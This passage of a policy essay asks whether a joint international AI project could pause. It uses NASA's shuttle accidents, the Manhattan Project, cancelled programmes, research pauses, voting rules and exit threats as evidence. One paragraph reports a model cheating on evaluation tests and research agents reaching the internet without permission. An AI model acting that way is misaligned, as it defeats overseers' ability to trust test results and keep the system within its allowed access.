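The same thing happened with the insulating foam on the shuttle's external fuel tank. NASA's rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could damage the shuttle, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in its August 2003 report that foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights with usable pictures. None of these losses had led to disaster, so NASA came to treat foam damage as a maintenance job between flights. In October 2002, a piece of foam from a ramp near the front of the tank hit one of the boosters. Managers chose not to class it as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required a formal resolution, and the deadline for studying it slipped until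 after Columbia's next flight.

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and about 82 seconds later foam from the same part of the tank struck the shuttle's left wing. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damage, which military satellites might have taken. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, ended the effort on 22 January after failing to find a formal requirement for the pictures. She and other managers already believed that foam could not endanger the shuttle. She was also due to manage launch preparations for the next flight, which a finding of danger would have delayed. On 1 February Columbia broke up over Texas while returning, killing all seven aboard.

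NASA had again set its own deadline. It had promised the White House and Congress that it would complete the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and it gave managers a screensaver that counted down to that date. The board found that schedule pressure had influenced how managers handled the foam, although nobody was racing NASA to finish a rival station.

The Rogers Commission had recommended a safety office that reported directly to the head of NASA, and NASA set one up. But 17 years later the shuttle's safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule.

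### When NASA did stop

NASA stopped flying the shuttle for 32 months after Challenger and for almost 30 after Columbia, longer than the few months MacAskill discusses or most pauses a careful planner would choose. NASA kept the shuttle grounded after Challenger even though two other American rockets, a Titan and a Delta, failed in the spring of 1986 and left the country short of ways to launch large satellites. The Soviet Union had just launched the first part of its Mir space station.

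NASA sometimes halted shuttle flights even when no one had died. In the summer of 2002, after an inspector found cracks in pipes that feed the main engines, it grounded the fleet for about four months. When Discovery flew in July 2005, the tank shed another large piece of foam, which missed the shuttle, and NASA stopped flying for almost another year. The two fatal accidents are famous because NASA handled the warnings before them badly, so they exaggerate how often it ignored danger. But the cracks were easier to act on because anyone could see them and engineers knew how to weld them. The foam problem had no such simple repair, and NASA kept flying despite it for two decades.

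Several things made the long groundings easier. Millions of people had seen the accidents, so nobody could argue that the danger was theoretical. Outside inquiries set conditions that NASA could not easily drop, and the Columbia board listed 15 changes to make before the next flight. The government also found other ways to do the shuttle's work. After Challenger, it moved military satellites to unmanned rockets, and President Reagan took the shuttle out of the commercial launch business. After Columbia, Russian Soyuz capsules kept a smaller crew on the space station. Congress kept funding the programme and bought a new shuttle to replace Challenger. Even the contractor, Thiokol, had paid work during the first grounding, because its engineers were redesigning their own joint.

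Schedule pressure returned a little over three years after the loss of Columbia. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer declined to approve the next launch because they were still worried about foam. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them, partly because further delay would have left less time for the remaining flights before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. The two officials did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and the flight was completed safely.

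### The same pressures in an AI project

A nearly complete training run is like the airline's unfinished plane. Pausing the run keeps the work, but going back to an earlier copy of the weights discards everything done since. When Anthropic discarded three days of training in February 2026, the loss was small. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading run in 2028 will cost $6.6 billion. If that spending were spread evenly over six months, going back three days would cost about $110 million, and going back three months $3.3 billion. Managers may fairly count that sum, because they would have to spend it again to get the same model. But it also gives them a strong motive to doubt any warning that the model picked up something dangerous months ago.

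Frequent checks would reduce that problem, since a fault that evaluators catch in the first week takes little work to fix. They would also let the project decide whether to stop before anyone has announced a launch date.

A data centre built for the next model creates pressure to start the training run, because idle chips lose value every day. Managers can create this pressure on purpose. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building plants before opponents noticed. With a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground, he said, "no one in their right mind will stop us". The head of an AI project could create similar pressure by ordering chips for a run that evaluators have not yet approved.

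Other uses for the chips would weaken that tactic. In an experiment with 100 business students, McCain (1986) found that people put less into a failing investment when they had alternatives. Renting out the data centre or moving it to safety research would give an AI project such alternatives, as Soyuz and the unmanned rockets did for NASA. The project would also have an advantage NASA lacked, because it could keep selling its older models during a pause.

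Careers are harder to redirect. Researchers who have spent five years on a system will probably want to see it work, and Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) found that people also persist more after putting in more effort. Managers whose bonuses or promotions depend on a launch have a more obvious reason to continue. A project could pay staff the same during a pause and promote people who find serious faults, but it could not easily make the head of a cancelled model as famous as the head of a successful one.

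The reference project's contractors would depend on its board for their next contract. If the board sounded impatient when a company's engineers advised waiting, the company's managers might reverse the advice without being ordered to. Thiokol's managers did so, though NASA officials never formally instructed the company to approve the launch. Boards can reduce this risk by asking engineers directly for their views in writing before the managers meet, and by continuing to pay contractors during a halt.

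Safety staff who report to the head of the programme would be in a similar position. They would need approval for money, staff and access to the model from a boss who had promised the member governments a launch date. NASA's experience suggests that a formally separate safety office is not enough if the programme still pays the people who do the daily checks.

Normalisation of deviance may be the most serious of these pressures, because it affects people who want to be careful. If a project's model cheats on its tests as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's, and the next model cheats equally often, the project might record that as no worse than before. OpenAI's research agents reached the internet without permission in more than one episode that year, and staff could come to see such escapes as faults to patch rather than evidence about what the models tend to do. OpenAI stopped work in both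 July and September, so its staff had not reached that point, and its largest pause came after the later, less harmful episode.

A good record would also mean less for an AI project than it did for NASA. The shuttle's joints changed little between flights, so 24 safe flights were some evidence about the 25th. A frontier project builds a different and more capable model each time, so the last model's safe behaviour is a much weaker reason to accept a familiar warning in the next.

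## What governments have done with risky programmes that had no foreign rival

The space shuttle was one programme at one agency. A broader test is to look at advanced programmes that a state ran, funded or licensed when no foreign competitor was setting the pace, and ask whether anyone halted them, who did it and why.

Few risky programmes have clearly had no foreign rival, because governments usually justify expensive technology by pointing at another country. The American atomic bomb project lost its rival partway through. The Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, had a possible European competitor that had not yet won approval. Laboratories in several countries were altering dangerous viruses when the United States paused its funding for such work in 2014, but none of them determined how fast the American research went. Japan's nuclear reactors belonged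 mostly to private utilities working under national energy policy, and no other country's reactors affected how long they stayed shut.

### The Manhattan Project after Germany fell behind

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb with British help, is the hardest case for supporters of a single AI project. Its leaders did not slow down once Germany was no longer a rival.

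The American atomic bomb project began as a race with Germany. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943. On his blog, Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein points out that Compton had no intelligence about German work, and that the warning also served his goal of speeding up the American programme. At about the same time, German officials were deciding that a bomb would take too much effort to justify a crash programme during the war.

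By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic programme was going nowhere, but American leaders were slow to accept this. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat the conclusion as final while any real doubt remained. In February the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told a few members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he told some of the same people that it had been in one "in the early part of this effort".

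In November 1944, eight months before the first American atomic test, a scientific intelligence mission called Alsos examined German documents in Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, who later called the documents "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons. At the time Goudsmit still wanted confirmation, and Groves was not fully convinced until Allied troops seized the German materials and scientists in the spring of 1945.

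Groves put the burden of proof on anyone who said the rival was gone. The leaders of a consolidated AI project could do the same by saying there might be a secret laboratory abroad, which is hard to disprove. The pressure to race can therefore continue, at least for a while, after the rivals are gone.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, once Germany was no longer a rival in building one. He says in *Rotblat Account* that the whole purpose of his being there had ended. Intelligence officers produced a dossier that portrayed him as a Soviet spy. Their chief conceded that it was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, without his colleagues having had the chance to consider his reason.

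Rotblat learned from other conversations why his colleagues stayed. Most often, they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

The officials above the scientists had a different purpose from the start. *"Always" the target?* (Makhijani, 1995) describes a meeting of the project's senior military committee in May 1943, when the race with Germany was supposedly at its height. The general view was that the best first target would be the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, partly because the Germans would learn more than the Japanese from a bomb that failed to explode. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Makhijani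 half a century later that the scientists had known nothing of this. Many scientists lost their reason for building the bomb when Germany dropped out of the race, but the officials did not.

Bernstein (1975) concludes in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945* that the main reason for using the bomb was to end the war quickly, and that impressing the Soviet Union was secondary. The second motive was real. Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though he published this four decades later. Groves (1945) wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the United States would be much safer if it continued to lead in atomic weapons. He thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, so even a rival that officials expected to be decades away strengthened the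 case for continuing.

Makhijani gives more weight to momentum and money. Spending had reached $100 million a month by mid-1944, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and Congress was getting restless. Patterson (1945), then Under Secretary of War, recorded that Representative Albert Engel would demand an investigation unless he learned more about the project. Jack Madigan, another War Department official, predicted that Congress wouldn't investigate if the project succeeded, but that if it failed, Congress wouldn't "investigate anything else". In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt of "relentless investigation and criticism" if the project failed.

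These men feared blame, which is a different motive from wanting to recover money already spent. That fear could also be a reason to stop. In the same memo Byrnes suggested that independent scientists review the project, because even eminent scientists may carry on rather than admit failure. He also suggested that it might continue on a smaller scale. Stimson persuaded Roosevelt that no review was necessary.

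The cost of finishing was a much better argument for continuing the Manhattan Project than the money already spent. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, puts total spending to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion, 73% of it on plant. At the mid-1944 rate, the eight months between Strasbourg and the first test would have cost $800 million, though the real figure was probably lower because much of the construction was ending. The Second World War cost the United States about $288 billion, or roughly $6.5 billion a month, so even $800 million was worth spending if the bomb shortened the war by four days.

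The war with Japan, rather than sunk costs, therefore explains most of the decision. If momentum alone had driven the project, it should have kept its pace after Japan surrendered. But *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that the expensive wartime plants declined and the programme languished until the late 1940s.

That slowdown is some evidence that a government with a monopoly eases off, but it came from neglect, not a decision to pause for safety. It also ended as soon as a rival appeared. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Five months later, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, against the recommendation of his scientific advisers.

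In August 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr warned Roosevelt that hiding the bomb from the Soviet Union would lead to an arms race, and left the White House believing that the president agreed. Less than four weeks later Roosevelt and Churchill decided to keep the secret and have Bohr watched. In 1945 a group of Chicago scientists tried to start a discussion about using the bomb on a country that had none, but Wellerstein says nobody in power took their proposals seriously. Fewer than a dozen people controlled wartime policy on the bomb, and Roosevelt's advisers had hidden the project from Congress. A consolidated AI project that kept its models secret from foreign spies could easily end up controlled by as few people.

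### The collider that Congress cancelled

In October 1993 Congress cancelled the Super Collider, after about $2 billion had been spent and 14 miles of tunnel dug. The machine was designed to smash protons together at nearly three times the energy of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Safety played no part in the debate, so the case is mainly evidence that a government can abandon a project after spending heavily on it.

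*Looking Back* (1993), a review by the American Institute of Physics, gives rising costs as the first reason the collider was cancelled. Early estimates were a little over $4 billion. In 1989 a senior Department of Energy official said the government would either build the collider for $5.9 billion "or we are not going to build it at all". By 1993 the department's own estimate was just under $11 billion, almost 90% over that limit, but it kept building until outsiders with power over the budget made it stop.

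The House of Representatives needed several attempts to end the Superconducting Super Collider. Its October 1993 vote was the third time in 16 months that it had rejected the spending, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Pulls the Plug on Super Collider* (1993). After the House voted 280 to 150 against the spending in June, negotiators from the two chambers' appropriations committees restored all the money. On 19 October the House voted 282 to 143 to send them back with orders to end the project, according to AIP's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993).

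Supporters of the Super Collider appealed to sunk costs. The Los Angeles Times' *Measure to Kill Super Collider Goes to Clinton* quotes Senator Bennett Johnston listing ten years, three presidents, $2 billion and 10,000 employees, and complaining that the country had lost its nerve. He could not make the sound argument that little remained to be spent, because finishing would have cost about another $9 billion. The Senate still passed the bill cancelling the collider by 89 votes to 11, though the bill also covered other energy and water spending.

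Many people blamed the collider's defeat on the new members elected in 1992, who had never voted for it. Of the 113 first-term representatives in the decisive vote, 81 (72%) opposed it. But the other members also opposed it, by 201 to 111 (64%), so it would have lost without the newcomers. Most of the legislators who had watched the project grow were willing to give it up, which counts against the idea that early commitment traps governments.

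In June 1993 the House voted against the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC). AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993) reports that the space station, which was also expensive and had many of the same problems, survived by one vote that same week. AIP attributes this to the station supporting far more jobs in more places. An AI project that spread its data centres and contracts across many districts would gain the same protection.

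Riordan (2000), in *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider*, links the collider's cancellation partly to the end of the Cold War, which changed the government's priorities for science and its view of the deficit. Without a superpower rival, a prestigious machine was harder to justify. This supports the premise that rivalry makes programmes harder to stop, though the government cancelled the collider to save money, not for safety.

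Whether the Super Collider had a rival is debatable. The Large Hadron Collider was already being planned, and CERN's member states approved it in December 1994. CERN's *Superconducting Super Collider project cancelled* notes that the American decision left the Large Hadron Collider as the only candidate for a new machine of that type. But Washington had been asking other countries to share the cost, which it would hardly have done if it had been seriously racing them.

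The Large Hadron Collider also went far over budget. The 1996 estimate was 2.8 billion Swiss francs, and by 2009 the bill had passed 4.3 billion, yet the machine survived, as Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb point out in their history of the American collider. They recommend that governments attempt science projects on this scale only as international enterprises. But shared ownership makes a programme harder to cancel, which is less reassuring for a project whose danger lies in going too far.

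### A funding pause for risky virus research

Gain-of-function research gives microbes new abilities, and its controversial forms make viruses more harmful or easier to catch. In 2011 two teams with US government funding, Ron Fouchier's in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year while governments reviewed the rules, and then most of them resumed. They had stopped because the results alarmed the public and some of their colleagues, though nobody had fallen ill.

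The government's own pause came two years later, after several safety lapses. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, reported that dozens of its staff might have handled live anthrax by mistake. In July, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the CDC disclosed that it had accidentally sent a dangerous flu strain to another laboratory. None of these incidents involved gain-of-function research or made anyone ill.

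On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. It asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The pause had no deadline and was to last until the government adopted a policy for reviewing the research. Advisers commissioned a long study of risks and benefits, held public meetings and reported in 2016. NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, 38 months after it began.

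Francis Collins, then head of NIH, said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that his agency had since let ten of them go ahead. Five of the ten concerned flu and five concerned MERS, a virus that was killing people at the time. Officials may have paused too many projects at first, or they may have given way when scientists could name a benefit. Researchers outside the government could not easily tell which, because the agency made its decisions in private.

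Under the new policy, a panel reviewed the most dangerous proposals before the government could fund them. In early 2019 *Science* reported that the government had quietly approved new work by Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories, whose research had started the argument. Critics of the research could say that the three-year pause had changed the paperwork more than it had reduced the risk. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a second suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and another new policy.

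The pause affected only 21 projects, a tiny part of NIH's budget, and no voters were waiting for the results. Nobody has published a good estimate of the research it delayed. The pause shows that a government can keep a safety pause in place for years when few people notice the effects, but it is weak evidence about whether a government could do the same with a trillion-dollar programme.

### Japan's idle reactors

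Japan's nuclear shutdown was very expensive. Before March 2011, 54 reactors supplied more than a quarter of the country's electricity. On 11 March an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

Japan's reactors shut down one by one after the 2011 Fukushima accident, without a general order from the government. Japanese law required each reactor to stop for inspection after about 13 months of operation, and by custom its owner needed the agreement of the local governor and mayor to restart it. After the accident almost no governor would agree, and in July 2011 the government added stress tests. Reactors stayed off as they reached their inspection dates, and the last one shut down on 5 May 2012. Two restarted that July, amid large protests, and stopped again in September 2013. Japan then generated no nuclear power for almost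 two years.

The reactors stayed shut mainly because they had to stop regularly and operators needed permission to restart them, so nobody had to win an argument for closing them. If the law had let reactors run until somebody proved them unsafe, many would probably have kept running.

The halt also continued after the politicians who began it lost power. Shinzo Abe, who became prime minister in December 2012, wanted to restart the reactors. But parliament had by then created an independent regulator, whose stricter rules took effect in July 2013, and local leaders and the courts still had a say in restarts. In March 2016 a court barred two reactors from operating, which forced one that had just restarted to shut down. A higher court reversed the order a year later. The first reactor to pass the new rules restarted in August 2015. By the end of 2025, nearly 15 years after the accident, 14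 reactors had restarted under those rules.

The cost was easy to measure. Utilities burned imported gas, coal and oil instead, and the government estimated that the extra fuel cost ¥3.6 trillion in the 2013 financial year. That was about $36 billion at the exchange rate of the time, as much as it would cost to leave seven one-gigawatt AI sites idle for a year.

People also died because of it. Three economists, Matthew Neidell, Shinsaku Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, estimated that higher electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, causing about 1,300 extra deaths in Japan's largest cities from 2011 to 2014. By their count, the accident itself killed fewer people, almost all of them during or after the evacuation. The result depends on how well they separated the effect of prices from other changes after the disaster. Even so, it is a real example of the trade-off in Bostrom's calculations,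 in which waiting for safety also causes deaths. Few of the people who kept the reactors closed were making that comparison, because deaths from cold homes are scattered and hard to attribute, while the explosions at the reactor buildings had been shown on television.

In 2008, engineers at Tokyo Electric Power, which owned the plant, calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres might reach the site, far higher than it was built to withstand. Managers asked for more study and kept running the reactors.

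### An airliner with rivals

The American supersonic airliner, by contrast, had two foreign competitors, and Congress still cancelled it. President Kennedy announced the programme in June 1963, six months after Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, and the federal government paid most of the development costs. By 1971 both Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144 had flown, while Boeing had built only a mock-up and parts of a prototype.

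President Nixon argued for continuing the programme, partly because the country would lose aircraft sales and jobs to Europe. Opponents attacked the cost, the airport noise and the sonic boom. In 1964 the government had flown supersonic jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could never learn to live with the booms. Scientists had also begun to worry about damage to the upper atmosphere. In March 1971 the House voted by 215 to 204 to end funding, and the Senate agreed by 51 to 46. The programme had cost taxpayers about $1 billion.

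Two months later the House voted 201 to 197 to revive the aircraft. Boeing said that restarting would cost at least $500 million more because its teams had already broken up, and the Senate refused. Eight weeks had been enough to make a restart too expensive. If the managers of an AI project feared that they too would be unable to restart, they would resist even a short pause, and keeping staff and contractors together would matter as much as saving the weights.

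The rivals did not benefit from being ahead. The Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year, and Concorde never earned back what Britain and France had spent on it. A foreign rival makes it harder to stop a programme only if legislators think beating that rival is worthwhile.

### Cost and danger compared

| Programme | Foreign rival | Who halted it | Main reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
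| Manhattan Project, after November 1944 | None close | Nobody | None | The United States used two bombs in August 1945 |
| Super Collider | Debatable | Congress, October 1993, after $2 billion | Cost | Permanent end |
| Gain-of-function funding | None setting the pace | White House, October 2014, 21 projects | Danger | Funding resumed after 38 months |
| Japan's reactors | None | Local leaders and regulators, from 2011 | Danger | 14 reactors back by the end of 2025 |
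| Supersonic airliner | Britain and France, Soviet Union | Congress, March 1971, after about $1 billion | Cost, noise and pollution | Permanent end |

Cost ended two of the programmes in the table and danger interrupted two others, so the table doesn't show that governments cancel programmes for cost more readily than they pause them for danger. Japan's halt was by far the most expensive of the four, so governments will sometimes pay a great deal for safety.

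These programmes stopped in different ways, though. Congress could end the collider and the airliner through budgets it already controlled. The cost estimates were public, and a member who thought the price too high did not have to prove anything about risk. The safety halts came only after events that frightened the public, and officials then took years to write rules for restarting. A legislature tired of paying for a consolidated AI project could therefore end it quite quickly, but this would cancel the project, including its safety research, rather than pause it, and private developers might take up AI development again.

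The evidence that safety halts follow visible accidents looks stronger, though there are exceptions. Japan's halt and the two long groundings of the shuttle followed accidents. So did the funding pause of 2014, though those accidents harmed nobody and happened in other kinds of laboratory work. But the flu researchers stopped in 2012 because of their own results. In 1974 biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different species, before any accident, and most laboratories complied until a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules. Tokyo Electric Power admitted in 2002 that it had falsified safety records, and by April 2003 it had shut all 17 of its reactors for inspection, though nobody had been hurt.

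In the first two of these exceptions, the people doing the work knew enough to be worried, they would lose little by stopping, and nobody had promised the public a result. A scandal can evidently prompt a halt even without an accident. The exceptions were shorter or narrower than the halts that followed disasters. The Tokyo reactors began restarting within weeks because the government was anxious to avoid blackouts that summer.

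### Which cases get remembered

Five cases, chosen because they are famous and well documented, cannot show how often governments behave in these ways. If only half of all safety halts followed an accident, three halts picked at random would all follow accidents one time in eight. Choosing famous cases also makes this pattern more likely, because historians write more about a halt that came after a disaster than about an official who quietly refused to approve a test. Programmes that officials abandoned at the planning stage leave hardly any trace, and secret programmes may leave none.

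Looking only at programmes with no foreign rival also biases the sample. Governments compete over technologies that promise great power or wealth, so the ones nobody competes over tend to be less valuable and easier to give up. Typical examples are a collider with no practical use and a few virus studies. A consolidated AI project would be unusual in having no rival while still being immensely valuable.

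The best comparison would be a technology that becomes more valuable as it becomes more dangerous. A more capable AI model is more useful to customers and more dangerous if it misbehaves, so the reasons to stop and the temptation to continue grow together. The collider's benefits and dangers were not linked in this way. The link is weak in gain-of-function research, because a more transmissible virus may teach scientists more, but few people would profit from the knowledge. Japan's reactors did not become more valuable as people learned how dangerous they were, since a reactor produces the same electricity in its 20th year as in its first. The airliner's expected benefits shrank as its problems became clearer.

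Only the atomic bomb had this property in full, because its destructive power made it both useful and dangerous. Every advance towards a working bomb made officials keener to finish, and it is the only programme in the table that nobody halted. This is worrying, but it is one case, and its leaders were fighting a war in which thousands more people died with every month of delay. A peacetime AI project would not face that pressure, although a government that accepted Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day might feel that it did.

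## Votes on a pause and threats to leave

A government acting alone can shut its reactors or cancel its collider, but the members of a joint project have to vote on a pause first. The fifth premise is that the people in charge can decide to stop and hold to the decision. It could fail because too few members vote for a pause, or because one member threatens to leave unless the pause ends.

### One decision under three rules

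In the reference project, votes are proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders a combined 15%. Under the plan Forethought published, ordinary decisions need a simple majority of votes. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. MacAskill's examples of major decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, deploying a model and releasing its weights. His list includes neither pausing nor starting a training run.

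If a pause is an ordinary decision, the United States could impose or refuse one by its vote alone, even if all eight other founders disagreed.

If a pause is a major decision, it needs the United States and at least five other founders, so any four founders could block it. Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and New Zealand could block a pause together, although they have only about 12% of the founders' population.

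The members could instead make continuing past a capability threshold the major decision. The same four founders, or the United States alone, could then force a stop by voting against continuing.

| Rule | Only the United States wants to pause | Four other founders want to pause, the United States does not |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing is an ordinary decision | Pause | No pause |
| Pausing is a major decision | No pause | No pause |
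| Continuing is a major decision | Pause | Pause |

Suppose each founder is equally likely to favour or oppose a pause and decides independently. If the founders' condition settles the major votes, the project pauses 50% of the time under the first rule, 18% under the second and 82% under the third. Real governments would see the same evidence and influence each other, so the gap between the rules would be smaller, but the wording of the rule could still matter as much as the members' opinions.

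The requirement for two-thirds of the votes is a weaker check than it looks because companies can buy equity but cannot vote. If countries bought all of the 23% on offer and the free 10% also carried votes, the United States would need nearly 15% from others. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have at least 67.5% of the remaining votes and would meet the requirement alone. The draft treaty includes this requirement but not the condition about founders, so the United States might be able to make even major decisions by itself. Allies who want a say over pauses should therefore care more about restoring the founders' condition than about their 15%.

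Because deployment is already a major decision, four founders could keep a finished model from customers, but they could not stop the project from using it internally or training its successor. The responsible scaling policy also needs a two-thirds vote. If the United States needed the allies' votes to pass it, the allies could refuse to approve the policy unless it required their consent to continue past a threshold.

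### Switches and locked weights

MacAskill would also fit the project's data centres with kill switches that the leaders of every founding country would have access to, to protect against the United States seizing the data centres once it has AGI. He does not say whether one leader could use a switch alone or whether it would shut down every site, and the draft treaty does not mention the switches.

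If any one leader could shut everything down, a pause would need no vote. New Zealand, for example, could stop the project alone at any time. But if nine leaders had that power, one of them could also halt the project when almost nobody else wanted to. If each had an independent 5% chance of using the switch in a given year, the chance that at least one would use it is 37%. A leader could also threaten to use it in an unrelated trade dispute. Using the switch would stop safety research and the older models that customers rely on, too.

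Requiring four leaders to act together, the same number that can block a major decision, would make mistakes and blackmail less likely. It would not solve the problem of who controls the buildings. Half of the project's computing power would be on American territory, where the US government could send engineers to disconnect the switches. The other founders could do the same at the sites they host.

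The plan's other safeguard might be more useful for holding a pause. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt each model's weights and give every founder a part, and six founders would have to agree to decrypt them. Chips need readable weights while they train or run a model, so encryption would not stop work already under way. But if the project locked its newest model at the start of a pause, four founders could keep it locked, whatever share of the votes the United States held.

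### How Intelsat and CERN counted votes

Intelsat, MacAskill's model, began in 1964 with American control and some protection for allies. As Hadshar (2025) explains in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, the United States started with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so some Europeans had to agree. For budgets, contracts, launches and decisions about the satellites, the extra share dropped to 8.5% if members could not agree within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not prevent it.

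An AI project that copied the 60-day rule would let Washington wait out cautious allies. The rule suited satellites, where delay mainly cost money. A safety-focused project could reverse it, making it easier to stop the longer a dispute about danger lasted.

Reaching a quick agreement in 1964 required a promise to renegotiate, and the United States lost influence when that happened. The permanent agreement, reproduced in INTELSAT (2021), took effect in 1973 and capped each board member's share of the votes at 40%. Substantive decisions needed the support of either four board members with two-thirds of the votes or all but three board members, regardless of their share of the votes. The second route let a large enough group overrule the United States. On a board of the reference project's nine founders, six of the other eight could have approved a pause that Washington opposed.

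MacAskill's draft treaty is also interim. Its members must replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If the replacement followed Intelsat's example, the allies would get a real vote on pausing only after the period when pauses would probably matter most.

Each CERN member state has one vote, however much it pays. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires two-thirds of all member states to approve a new programme or a change to its definition, and two-thirds of those voting to pass the programmes' budgets. In an AI project with nine members and the same rules, four could block the budget. Continuing would then come close to requiring a major decision, though blocking the budget would also halt safety work. The United States is unlikely to accept one vote in nine in a project it mostly pays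 for.

Hadshar reports that Intelsat made most of its decisions unanimously. Members who meet several times a year have reasons to avoid outvoting each other. But Intelsat's disputes were about contracts and money, and unanimity would be much harder to maintain on a decision to halt the AI project entirely.

### When a threat to leave works

A member that loses a vote can still threaten to leave. Let *S* be what it expects to gain by staying through the pause, *T* what it could achieve outside using whatever it takes with it, and *F* the penalty for leaving. The threat is credible if *T* − *F* is greater than *S*. Even a credible threat works only if the other members would lose more from the departure than from giving way.

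In the example below, an impatient member A and a cautious member B run a project together. The figures are gains in billions of dollars, including what each member thinks safety is worth.

| Outcome | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Together, no pause | 115 | 40 |
| Together, one-year pause | 100 | 70 |
| Apart, A keeps most of the chips and staff | 110 | 20 |
| Apart, B withholds equipment that A needs | 90 | 45 |

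Suppose a pause has begun and A would keep most of the chips and staff if it left. Leaving would give A 110 instead of the 100 it gets under the pause, so its threat to leave is credible. B would get 20 if A left and 40 if the work resumed, so B agrees to end the pause. Their combined payoff falls from 170 to 155.

Now suppose the project is running without a pause and B makes equipment that A cannot replace. B would get 45 by leaving and 40 by staying, so it can credibly threaten to leave unless the project pauses. A would get 90 without B and 100 with the pause, so A agrees to pause. The two cases have the same members with the same opinions and differ only in who would cope better with a split.

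A penalty of 15 for leaving would preserve the pause in the first case, because A would get only 95 outside. In the second case, B would get 30 outside, so its threat would fail and the project would continue. A general exit penalty therefore protects whatever the project is already doing, which might be dangerous.

B could also pay A to wait. Any payment between 10 and 30 would make A better off than leaving and B better off than giving in. In a real project, the cautious members could give up part of their income from older models during the pause, or pay more than their share of the fixed costs.

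In the reference project, the United States would mostly be in A's position. It would host half of the computing power, and its companies would probably employ most of the researchers. The Netherlands comes closest to B, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But refusing to sell new machines would take a year or more to reduce the supply of chips much, and the chips already in the data centres would keep working. Threats to end a pause would therefore usually be stronger than threats to impose one.

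Any member that left to train its own models would also bring back race pressure. Even if the project's founders had no close rival abroad, the departing member would immediately become one, with trained staff and knowledge of the project's methods. In the standard race model, even a single rival can sharply raise the risk of disaster, so the other members would have strong reasons to give in to a threat to leave.

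A member that left the project would face the same danger, with less of the joint safety work to rely on. If it believed that the next system had a 20% chance of killing everyone, leaving to build that system alone would make little sense. Threats to leave therefore work best when the member doubts the warning signs, which it easily could because test results are often unclear.

### Four attempts to leave

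Britain tried to leave the Concorde project in October 1964, days after Labour won a general election and discovered how bad the public finances were. The 1962 treaty with France had no withdrawal clause. Government lawyers warned that France could sue in the International Court of Justice and win heavy damages, and in January 1965 ministers announced that they would continue. Development eventually cost more than £1 billion, several times the original estimate.

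In the model's terms, *F* was so high that Britain's threat was empty. The treaty protected the project very well against a government that had a good case for stopping. MacAskill's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause either. International law generally requires 12 months' notice to withdraw from such a treaty, if it permits withdrawal at all. An allied government that wanted to leave a reckless AI project could be in the same position as Britain.

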